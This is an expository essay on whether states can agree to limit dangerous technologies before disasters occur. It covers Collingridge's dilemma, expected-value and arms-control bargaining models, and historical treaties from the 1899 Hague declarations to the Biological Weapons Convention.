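# Acting Before a Technological Disaster: Early International Agreements and the Role of Experts

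## What it means to act before a disaster, and why it is hard

International agreements on dangerous technologies restrict what states, companies or laboratories may build, sell, test or use. Governments have made them for poison gas, biological weapons, nuclear tests and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, mostly after people had seen the harm. Since 1945 some scientists and diplomats have worried that a few technologies could do so much damage in their first serious accident, or their first use in war, that a treaty signed afterwards would come too late. Atomic energy raised this worry first, and genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) have raised it again. People still dispute whether governments can agree on limits in advance and how much expert warnings help.

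Most of the technologies at issue are *emerging*, a term that policy documents use loosely. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) tried to define it more precisely in *What Is an Emerging Technology?* They drew five attributes from twelve social-science studies that defined the term. These are radical novelty, fairly fast growth, coherence (it remains recognisable as one technology over time), prominent impact, and uncertainty. The uncertainty arises because an emerging technology's largest effects still lie in the future, so nobody can measure them yet. Their definition of novelty includes using an old method for a new purpose, which matters for dangerous research. The Dutch researchers who showed in 2012 how to make the H5N1 bird flu virus far more contagious used fairly common laboratory techniques, as the political scientist Trager noted in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*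 (2022).

In this section, *disaster* has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. It is harm to very many people, so severe that no later policy could repair it. This definition draws on the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, which rates the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), severity (how badly) and probability. The definition needs only the first two. Ozone depletion was global but counts as only damaging on the report's scale, and the ozone layer should recover by the middle of this century. Warming of 6°C would be global and catastrophic. Existential risks, at the far end of the scale, threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

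An *early agreement* is an international agreement that states make about a technology before it has caused the harm they want to prevent. A *late agreement* responds to harm that has already occurred. Whether an agreement is early or late depends on the harm in question. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, was late with respect to the bombing of Hiroshima but early with respect to a nuclear war that would starve much of the world. A *warning event* is an accident, discovery or demonstration that makes a larger future danger visible without being that disaster. An agreement prompted by a warning event still counts as early.

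Governments can use such an agreement to prevent a technology, to limit who may have it or how it is used, or to prepare for its effects. Prevention is the most ambitious aim. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, may not develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. The Hague Convention of 1899 limited use by barring poison gas and expanding bullets in war, and the nuclear regime limits possession by largely confining the bomb to a small group of states. Governments that prepare for effects accept that the technology will exist and try to make its failures survivable, for example through early detection of new pathogens or sturdier power grids. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this societal resilience and give it an important role because other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. A country can do much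 of this preparation alone, but it cannot prevent a technology if its rivals go on building it.

### When the first error cannot be repaired

People have made most technologies safe by using them, watching them fail and fixing them. In civil aviation, airlines and regulators track even minor failures, and fatal accidents have declined for decades. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article on how industrial democracies have managed such hazards, observes that millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started cleaning them up, but that regulation then caught up. The article considers this a success only if nature is resilient enough to avoid collapse before the rules take effect.

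Learning from a failure requires that enough people and institutions survive it and that its cause can still be contained. An engineered pathogen that spread worldwide might meet neither requirement. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from a research group then at Oxford, concluded that governments cannot rely on trial and error for dangers of this kind and have no historical frequencies from which to estimate the odds. Waiting until the technology is close may not help much, because the final stage of development can be short. Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs came only six years before Hiroshima.

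Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some of the physicists who built the bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. From what they understood of the physics, this looked exceptionally unlikely, but in their report on the question they still described further work as "highly desirable". If they were wrong, they could not correct the mistake in a later test. They went ahead, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, treats the test as a precedent for choices people must make without hindsight.

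This argument has limits, because people can often learn about large failures from smaller ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the safety record of civilian nuclear power partly to that kind of learning and partly to redundant layers of protection, so that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to very little radiation. Trial and error fails completely only when there are no small failures, or when they look nothing like the large one. It is hard to know beforehand whether this is the case, and a clean record helps less than one might think. Trager calculates that a 1% yearly chance of nuclear destruction would make destruction all but certain over a thousand years. Yet a civilisation facing that same yearly risk would have about a 60% chance of getting through its first fifty years unharmed and feeling fairly safe.

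Restraint also has a downside, because a society that refuses a risky technology goes on living with whatever problem the technology would have solved. Baum's example is injecting particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, which might avert much of the harm of global warming. But if a war or a pandemic interrupted the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly when people were already in trouble. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad the warming would otherwise get, not just on the worst case.

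### Collingridge's dilemma

A government that accepts the case for acting early still faces a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). While a technology is young, nobody knows enough about its harms to show that control is warranted. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive.

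A technology becomes harder to change because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Firms invest in the technology and people arrange their lives around it, so both have reasons to resist change. When Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s, getting rid of cars was no longer practical. Competition between firms or between states makes the problem worse. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, highlight a neglected part of the theory, which holds that once competitors all picture the future in terms of one technology, they race to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives.

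Still, the dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because it conflates ignorance of a technology with ignorance of how it might hurt people. *Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes the two. A new machine may emit a familiar pollutant whose chemistry is already understood. Similarly, epidemiologists can say something useful about how an engineered virus would spread before one escapes. Technologies also differ in how easily they can be controlled. Research laboratories depend on public money and belong to small professional communities, so funders can halt an experiment far more easily than a regulator can halt an industry. The hard cases are diffuse technologies whose harms depend on how people choose to use them. The article puts AI and synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and organisms) among the technologies that are hardest to define.

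Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He advised keeping several technical options open, favouring many small installations over a few huge ones, and keeping down the "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. This is sensible for power stations, but it is not enough for a technology whose first failure might be the disaster, because it is a careful form of trial and error and assumes that a mistake leaves time for the remedy.

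The advice favours restraint, though, when applied to the rule instead of the machine, because a government can lift a ban but nobody can call back a released pathogen. Trager argues for a similar bias towards the status quo where effects are uncertain and perhaps irreversible. But rules can also become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves societies exposed. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests either trying to predict as early as possible the futures a technology might bring, or keeping regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence. Flexible rules are useful only if the people who write them can keep up.

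### The pacing problem

Institutions often cannot act in time. Legal scholars use the term *pacing problem* for the tendency of legislatures, regulators and courts to move more slowly than technology does. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents this problem as compounding Collingridge's dilemma. The period in which a technology is easy to control may end before institutions have decided whether to control it.

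In an extreme example from 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it because they feared it might destroy the Earth. Physicists had assessed the danger and were confident enough to proceed. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years, which would have been too late if the opponents had been right.

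AI has been advancing faster than diplomacy, which is slow because each state has to consent. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By contrast, according to Trager, governments had been discussing weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator for eight years when they met in Geneva in December 2021, and they barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks.

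A new technology does not always need new law, so the gap can be smaller than it looks. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, points out that AI mostly transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, and that early efforts to regulate cyberspace sometimes went too far. This is somewhat reassuring for fraud or faulty products, but less so where existing law provides only for punishment or compensation after the event.

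### Real dangers and false alarms

Early control of a technology can be worth its cost even if the disaster would probably never have happened. If a technology has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000 units (of money, lives, or anything else that can be added up), the expected loss is the chance multiplied by the size, or 100 units. If early control costs the government 20 units and halves the chance, the expected loss falls by 50 units, which is more than the control costs.

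The Future of Humanity Institute did a calculation of this kind in dollars. It valued all future economic activity at over $2,000 trillion and assumed a 10% chance, spread evenly over a century, of a catastrophe that would destroy a tenth of that value. Insurance against such a catastrophe would be worth at least $200 billion a year. The 10% chance came from participants at a conference on global risks, who presumably rate such risks higher than most people do, so the result deserves less trust than the method.

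Now suppose that five technologies look equally alarming, but only one is dangerous and nobody can tell which. Controlling all five costs 100, and the expected gain is still 50. Controlling one at random costs 20 and gains 10 on average. On these numbers a sensible government does nothing, even though it knows that one of the technologies is dangerous.

Controlling all five technologies would be worthwhile if it cost less than 10 per technology. If experts can identify the dangerous one, the government again pays 20 for a gain of 50, so it could spend up to 30 on the study that identifies it. Even if the experts are sometimes wrong, controlling the technology they choose is worthwhile when they are right more than 40% of the time, since 40% of 50 is 20. A blind guess would be right 20% of the time.

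More generally, let *p* be the chance of disaster, *L* the loss, *r* the fraction of the chance that control removes, *c* the cost of controlling one technology and *n* the number of technologies that look alike. Controlling them all pays only if

*r* × *p* × *L* > *n* × *c*.

A large enough *L* can outweigh everything else. If the loss in the example were ten times larger, a government could control up to 25 look-alikes before it was worse off overall. The Global Priorities Project applies this reasoning to extinction, arguing that even a tiny probability of preventing it has huge expected value because extinction would cancel an immense future. Taken literally, this argument would justify controlling almost anything that somebody found alarming, and the Project cautions against overconfidence in it. The cost *c* can also be large if the technology on hold would have cured diseases.

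The calculation so far is for the world as a whole. If the world is divided into ten equal states, each receives 5 of the 50. A state that pays the 20 alone would be 15 worse off, although all ten would be better off if each paid 2. The Global Priorities Project gives this as one reason to expect too little prevention, since the country that acts bears the full cost and keeps a small part of the benefit. This is why states need agreements. It also makes the experts' job harder, because they have to persuade several governments at once, some of them hostile to one another.

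That leaves two questions to examine in the historical record. Can states agree on limits before the harm occurs? And can experts get them to do so, by distinguishing real dangers from false alarms and then convincing governments and the public?

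## The argument that states act only after harm

A pessimist about early agreements can argue from history in four steps:

1. States adopted most of their major controls on dangerous technologies after somebody had used the technology or it had caused a disaster.
2. When states tried to set limits earlier, they mostly failed.
3. The causes of those failures are still at work.
4. States are therefore unlikely to agree on limits for new technologies before the harm occurs.

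Examples of late controls are easy to find. The treaties against chemical weapons, anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions all came after armies had used those weapons for years. Much of the evidence for the claim that early attempts fail comes from the decades around the First World War, when governments tried to restrain gas, air attack and submarines while all three were still new.

### Gas, balloons and submarines

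At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments promised in the *Declaration (IV,2) Concerning Asphyxiating Gases* not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of past attempts to limit weapons, describes how little this achieved. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914. Germany fired gas shells at British troops that October and at Russian troops in January 1915, with no effect. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the Allied trenches. The cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and by the end of the war the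 armies had fired 66 million gas shells.

Governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. All the major powers had gas when the Second World War broke out, but they hardly used it on the battlefield. Japan did use some against China, which had no gas of its own.

So an early ban failed, a disaster followed and a late ban held, as the pessimist would expect. But Scharre and Lamberth treat the protocol as only a secondary reason that the late ban held. By 1939 commanders had learned from the first war that gas would not win battles, and they knew that the enemy would answer in kind. In 1915 they had not known this and were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and Germany feared that France would get gas weapons first. If a new weapon turned out to be decisive, though, governments might want it more after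 its first use.

The Hague conference of 1899 also prohibited dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*). The ban came before anyone had flown an aeroplane. Germany, France and Russia ratified it, but Britain did not join (Dutch government Treaty Database, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*). It expired in September 1905. By the time Belgium proposed renewing it in 1907, aviation had advanced and the great powers had become more reserved about a ban. A newspaper reported at the time that thirty states supported renewal in committee and five, including France and Russia, voted against it, while Germany would agree only if every other state did (Papers Past, *The Peace Convention*). Of the great powers,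 only Britain and the United States ratified the new declaration (Swedish legal site lagen.nu, *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*).

These gaps soon mattered in the war between Italy and Turkey. In November 1911, a member of the British parliament asked whether the two countries had observed the balloon ban, and the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, answered that Italy had never signed it and the Sultan had never ratified it (Hansard, 1911). When a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège in 1914 and killed nine civilians, Germany did not break the ban, because it was no longer bound by it. This supports the pessimist's argument more than a breach would, because the great powers on the European continent accepted a limit while balloons were of little military use and declined to renew it once aircraft looked promising.

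Governments failed to control submarines both before and after they had seen the harm. Russia proposed a ban in 1899, but the delegates, many of whom thought submarines would only defend coasts, voted it down. That left the customary law of the sea, under which a warship could sink a merchant vessel only after warning it and providing for the safety of its crew. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarine crews obeyed the rules at first anyway. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to fire on pursuing submarines. Germany began to sink ships without warning, and in 1917 it declared unrestricted submarine warfare.

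At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but France and others objected. Governments instead reaffirmed the old rules, in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and again in 1936. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rules, but he relaxed the order within weeks. In 1941 the United States Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

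The interwar submarine rules were agreed after submarines had already done harm, so their failure counts against the idea that states succeed once they have been hurt. It is not evidence that early agreements fail. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure to the kind of rule. Armies could follow "no gas" and see at once if the enemy did not, but the submarine rules allowed attacks in some circumstances and not in others, and they broke down because of the practical difficulties of war.

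Most controls came late, but this is weak evidence about an early attempt's chance of success, because governments may seldom have tried to act early. Suppose that states attempted ten early agreements and reached five, and attempted sixty late ones and reached twenty. Then 80% of all agreements would be late, although early attempts succeeded half the time and late ones only a third of the time. The pessimist's argument therefore depends on the claim that early attempts mostly fail, which rests on a small sample. The Hague conference of 1899 banned three new kinds of weapon. The bans on gas and on bombs dropped from the air failed, but armies have generally respected the ban on expanding bullets. The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy also failed, but a number of later treaties are evidence against the pessimist's claim.

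With so few cases, the argument needs a cause that would go on producing failures.

### Why rivals arm when a deal would suit both

At the 1899 Hague conference, Russia wanted a five-year freeze on the size of armies. The Belgian chairman of the committee asked how states would fix and verify the numbers. The conference unanimously judged a general limit on armaments premature, according to Holls's *The Opening of the Conference*, a chapter in a history of the meeting.

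*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a theory of why rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. If two rivals can foresee where an arms race would leave them, they could in principle agree to divide what they dispute in the same way and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that is not cheating could prove it by letting inspectors in.

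Their model has two states, A and B. B can arm, and A wants to stop it. The two divide a disputed prize worth 1 in each period, and the game can go on forever. In each period, A either makes B an offer or ends the game by taking a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in arms. When an investment succeeds, A learns of it at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. When it fails, A may not notice, and B can try again.

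Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or fights. A knows that B is arming. As Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix, B stays closed because what inspectors learned would help A in a conflict, not because it wants to hide its intentions.

Both states could avoid these costs if B promised not to arm and A gave it a larger share of the prize in return. Suppose first that B lets no inspectors in, so that A has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Such a deal is possible if and only if

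δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*].

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shows how much the states value the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that one period of investment gives B its new weapons.
- τ is the chance that A's own intelligence detects an investment by B.
- *S* is the surplus from the deal. It equals the value of the whole prize over time, which is 1/(1 − δ), minus what A and B would get between them if the deal broke down.
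- *k* is what one period of investment costs B.
- *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons.
- *V* is what B would get if A caught it cheating and the two went back to having no deal.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the gain from new weapons multiplied by the chance of getting them soon, minus the cost of the investment. The left side is the most A can threaten to take away. A can reward B with at most *S*, since beyond that A would do better without a deal. B loses the reward if its new weapons appear, which has probability λ, or if the investment fails and A detects that B invested, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

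If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.2, *S* = 2 and *W* − *V* = 5, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.25. If A can detect nothing, the left side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2, or 0.18. This is less than 0.25, so B would cheat and there is no deal. If A has a one-in-ten chance of noticing each attempt, the left side rises to 0.9 × 0.19 × 2, or 0.342, and the deal holds. The left side equals the temptation when the detection rate is just over 4%.

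A does not need to see very much for the deal to hold. At a detection rate of 10%, B would have slightly better than even odds of getting its weapons before A noticed if it were determined to cheat. But B would still stand to lose more by cheating than it could expect to gain.

A faster technology needs much closer monitoring. If λ doubles to 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, A has to detect about 24% of attempts instead of 4%. Dual-use technologies are even harder to limit because cheating looks like ordinary business, which lowers τ. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, since a warship is large and hard to mistake for a civilian product.

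### How inspections can destroy a deal

If A's own intelligence is too weak to show whether B is arming, B can allow inspections. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. B could always let A see enough without harming itself.

An inspector who searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. An agreement with inspections must therefore reveal enough for state A to trust state B, but not so much that A can use what it learns to attack B or win an arms race. This tension is called the *transparency–security trade-off*. If A needs to see more than B can safely show, no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

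Coe and Vaynman write the security requirement as

1 + δ*W*ᴬ − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where *W*ᴬ is what A could expect from a conflict while B is open to inspection. Under a deal, A must get at least as much as it would by turning on B. B must get at least as much as it would by throwing the inspectors out and arming. If the two amounts add up to more than the whole prize, nobody can satisfy both states.

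In the example above, the whole prize is worth 10 over time, and a surplus of 2 means that A and B would have 8 between them without a deal. Suppose conflict is worth 7.5 to A and 0.5 to B, and the new weapons would raise B's figure to 5.5. The security requirement is then 1.7 + 0.9*W*ᴬ ≤ 10, so a deal is possible only if *W*ᴬ, the value of conflict to A, is at most about 9.2. If inspections raised that value from 7.5 to 9, a deal would still be possible. If they raised it to 9.5, A would rather fight a rival whose weaknesses it now knew than keep rewarding it for staying unarmed. B can foresee this, so it refuses inspections.

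The severity of the trade-off depends on what B keeps near the thing A wants to check. Plants that produce uranium or plutonium for bombs are large, slow and few, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that B could do at many military bases and disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. A ban on building weapons would therefore need far more intrusive inspections than a ban on producing the material. Secretive governments also have more to lose from inspections than governments whose newspapers already report on military affairs.

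### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three sets of negotiations. The first concerned Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programmes between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once the United Nations lifted sanctions. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before 1991, and important parts of the rest became known only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

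Inspectors could have settled the matter, but they would have had to search Saddam's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded his life. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites linked to Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

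Some scholars have argued instead that Saddam stayed ambiguous to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this because the political scientist Gregory Koblentz found no evidence for it. But even by their account, the trade-off was so severe partly because the US government wanted Saddam gone. If it had been content to leave him in power, knowing the layout of his palaces would have been less useful to it.

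The interwar powers offer a neater comparison, because the same governments tried to limit several kinds of weapon and succeeded with only one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the tonnage of large warships and set ratios between the five main naval powers. It had no provision for inspections and did not need one, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one.

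Attempts to limit armies and air forces, however, failed. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, since the victors had closely supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles and believed that the supervision worked. But Britain did not want inspectors at home because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

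The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964, but agreed on a similar idea in SALT I in 1972. In between, satellites had become good enough for each side to count the other's missile silos without inspectors. Satellites could not, however, keep track of the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive factories. The two sides settled on intrusive inspections with access to a single production site, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

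According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They conclude that the trade-off explains a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. That figure measures the size of the races, but not how much of the spending a better inspection scheme would have saved. The interwar and Cold War comparisons are stronger evidence, because agreement became possible only where monitoring was easy or safe.

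### What brings adversaries to agree

A theory of why agreements are rare must also explain the ones that exist. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) identifies about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them slightly more common than wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so it is not a count of early agreements. But she can use it to study the circumstances in which states signed.

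Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival country often helps states reach an agreement. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests make other governments less sure what to expect, and she thinks this uncertainty can help even though it also gives them reason to be careful. States that had trusted each other informally start to *hedge* by putting their understanding in writing and adding some light reporting. States that had expected each other to cheat may begin *risking* a deal, because there is now some chance that it would work, but they insist on strict monitoring in case it does not.

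A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat has no reason to negotiate. If a change of leadership lowers that estimate to 50%, a deal with good inspections may be worth trying, even though the government has no evidence that the new leader is more honest than the old one.

Vaynman's main example is again the INF Treaty. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leadership really meant to cooperate, and therefore how much verification the treaty needed. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December. Doubt may have helped, as Vaynman thinks, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a change in Soviet policy. Gorbachev's government had concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

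If Vaynman is right, an event unrelated to the weapon can make an agreement possible. Governments that wanted early limits on a technology could have a proposal ready for the next change of leadership in a rival state, rather than wait for an accident.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The third step of the pessimist's argument is weak because Coe and Vaynman explain why agreements are rare, but not why they come late. In their model, A and B make their deal before B has the new weapons, and no disaster occurs. A disaster might convince both states that conflict would do them more harm than they had thought, and so increase the surplus from a deal, but it would not make B's secrets any safer from inspectors. If the trade-off is the obstacle, it would remain after a disaster.

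The argument that states act only after harm relies on the ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. Scharre and Lamberth note that states hesitate to give up a weapon whose military value they do not yet know, and may not grasp how horrible it is until somebody uses it. Early drafters also guess wrong about the technology, as they did when they banned gas in shells but not gas released from canisters. These difficulties will recur. Experts can sometimes reduce them, though an army's fear of being inspected is harder to change.

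Even where both obstacles are present, "unlikely" does not mean "impossible", and negotiations are cheap next to a catastrophe.

The record may also make early agreements look less successful than they have been. The attack at Ypres is documented in archives and famous poems. If a treaty prevents an attack, there is nothing to write about, and people may later decide that the danger was never serious. A sceptic can fairly reply that attacks that never happened are not evidence either, and that restraint often has a simpler explanation, since many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective to begin with. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) also points out that states often use negotiations to gain an edge over a rival, so a treaty can look like shared restraint when it mainly protects the side that is ahead. On these views, some early agreements show only that no powerful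 state wanted the weapon, or that a powerful state wanted to keep others from having it.

That reply is strongest against bans on marginal weapons and weaker against the treaties Coe and Vaynman describe, which limited battleships and nuclear missiles. Those treaties don't look like lucky exceptions, because the theory that explains why agreements are rare also explains when to expect them. Agreement is more likely when the thing to be limited is large, slow to build and easy to tell from civilian products, or when inspectors can check it without seeing much else. Governments can sometimes create these conditions through better satellites, narrower sensors or an outside body that inspects and reveals only whether a state has complied. Both sides have to trust that body, and Iraq had good reason not to trust the inspectors sent there.

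A sceptic could accept all this and still point out that the technologies people worry about most tend to fail these tests. Software is small, easy to copy and useful to everybody. Scharre and Lamberth think that states could limit particular military uses of AI, but that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas". Governments may also limit the weapons they can count while leaving more dangerous ones unrestricted. The naval powers limited their battleships for fourteen years while building up the air forces that later destroyed cities in the Second World War.

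## Agreements made before the harm occurred

The Washington Naval Treaty limited ships that the naval powers already had. In six later treaties, states seem to have given up weapons before anyone used them, which would weaken the pessimist's case. These treaties cover Antarctica, outer space, the seabed, biological weapons, the use of the environment as a weapon, and blinding lasers.

An early treaty is a good precedent only if it meets four conditions. The harm must not yet have occurred when it was signed. The technology must have been feasible, since a ban on something nobody can build does not restrain anyone. At least one state must have had a reason to want the technology. Finally, the agreement must help explain why states later held back.

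| Treaty | Was the harm still ahead? | Was the technology feasible? | Did any state want it? | Did the treaty help to restrain states? | How do parties check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Probably | Inspections anywhere, at any time |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Probably | Visits to bases on the Moon, but no inspection of satellites |
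| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Yes | Probably | Hardly | There was little to restrain | Their own observation, then the UN Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Only for a deliberate pandemic | Yes | Yes | Some states, but not the Soviet Union | Complaints to the Security Council |
| Environmental Modification Convention (1977) | Not for cloud seeding | Only cloud seeding | Yes | Unclear | Complaints to the Security Council |
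| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Very nearly | Yes | Yes | Probably | No formal system |

### Antarctica, space and the seabed

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. In 1958 the United States, which wanted to keep the Cold War off the continent, invited eleven other governments to negotiate. The next year all twelve agreed to set aside territorial disputes and to ban military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests.

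Parties to the Antarctic Treaty may inspect one another's stations anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this while refusing inspections at home. The transparency–security trade-off would predict this, because inspecting an Antarctic weather station reveals nothing about how to attack Moscow. Soldiers help run and supply some stations, which the treaty allows, but no country is known to have armed one.

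Weapons in orbit were a more serious prospect, because by 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear warheads and rockets that could put them into space. Each submitted a draft treaty that year. Scharre and Lamberth recount that the Soviet Union at first tried to tie the subject to limits on short- and medium-range missiles. The two sides eventually agreed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and all weapons off the Moon. Neither gave up much, because a missile in a silo is always ready and is easier to control than a satellite, which passes over its target only at certain times.

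The Soviet Union came close to breaching the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. In the late 1960s it tested and deployed a missile that could send a nuclear warhead part of the way round the Earth on an orbital path. American officials decided that this did not breach the treaty, because the warhead would come down before it completed an orbit. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied this, then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

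Malta put the seabed on the United Nations' agenda in 1967, and the superpowers again did most of the negotiating. The Soviet Union wanted to remove all military equipment from the ocean floor and open every installation to inspection. The United States wanted to ban only nuclear weapons there, because it relied on seabed sensors to track Soviet submarines and did not want Soviet inspectors to visit the sensors. The treaty bans weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. The parties rely on their own observation to verify compliance, because the United States argued that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be too large to hide.

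No state is known to have broken the Seabed Treaty, but states seem to have little reason to break it. A submarine can hide a nuclear missile under the sea as well as a launcher on the seabed could, and it can move. Scharre and Lamberth find that states have kept war out of new places only where the boundary was clear and weapons there would have had little military value.

### Germs and the weather

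Before the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed, several states had built biological weapons, and Japan had used them to spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian study of past treaties, therefore treats the convention as a response to earlier use. The convention came after those attacks but before any deliberate pandemic.

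In 1968 Britain proposed that governments deal with germ weapons separately from chemical weapons, because treating them together had held up progress on both. The next year President Nixon ended the American programme to develop germ weapons. American trials had shown that aircraft could spread disease agents over large areas, but Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear bombs. They also worried that poorer countries could make them cheaply. Nixon acted before there was a treaty banning germ weapons, so the treaty does not explain why American restraint began, though it may explain why it lasted.

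The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

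Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. This seems generous, given that one of its main sponsors ran an enormous biological weapons programme in breach of it. The convention is a better precedent for persuading states to sign an agreement than for making them comply with it.

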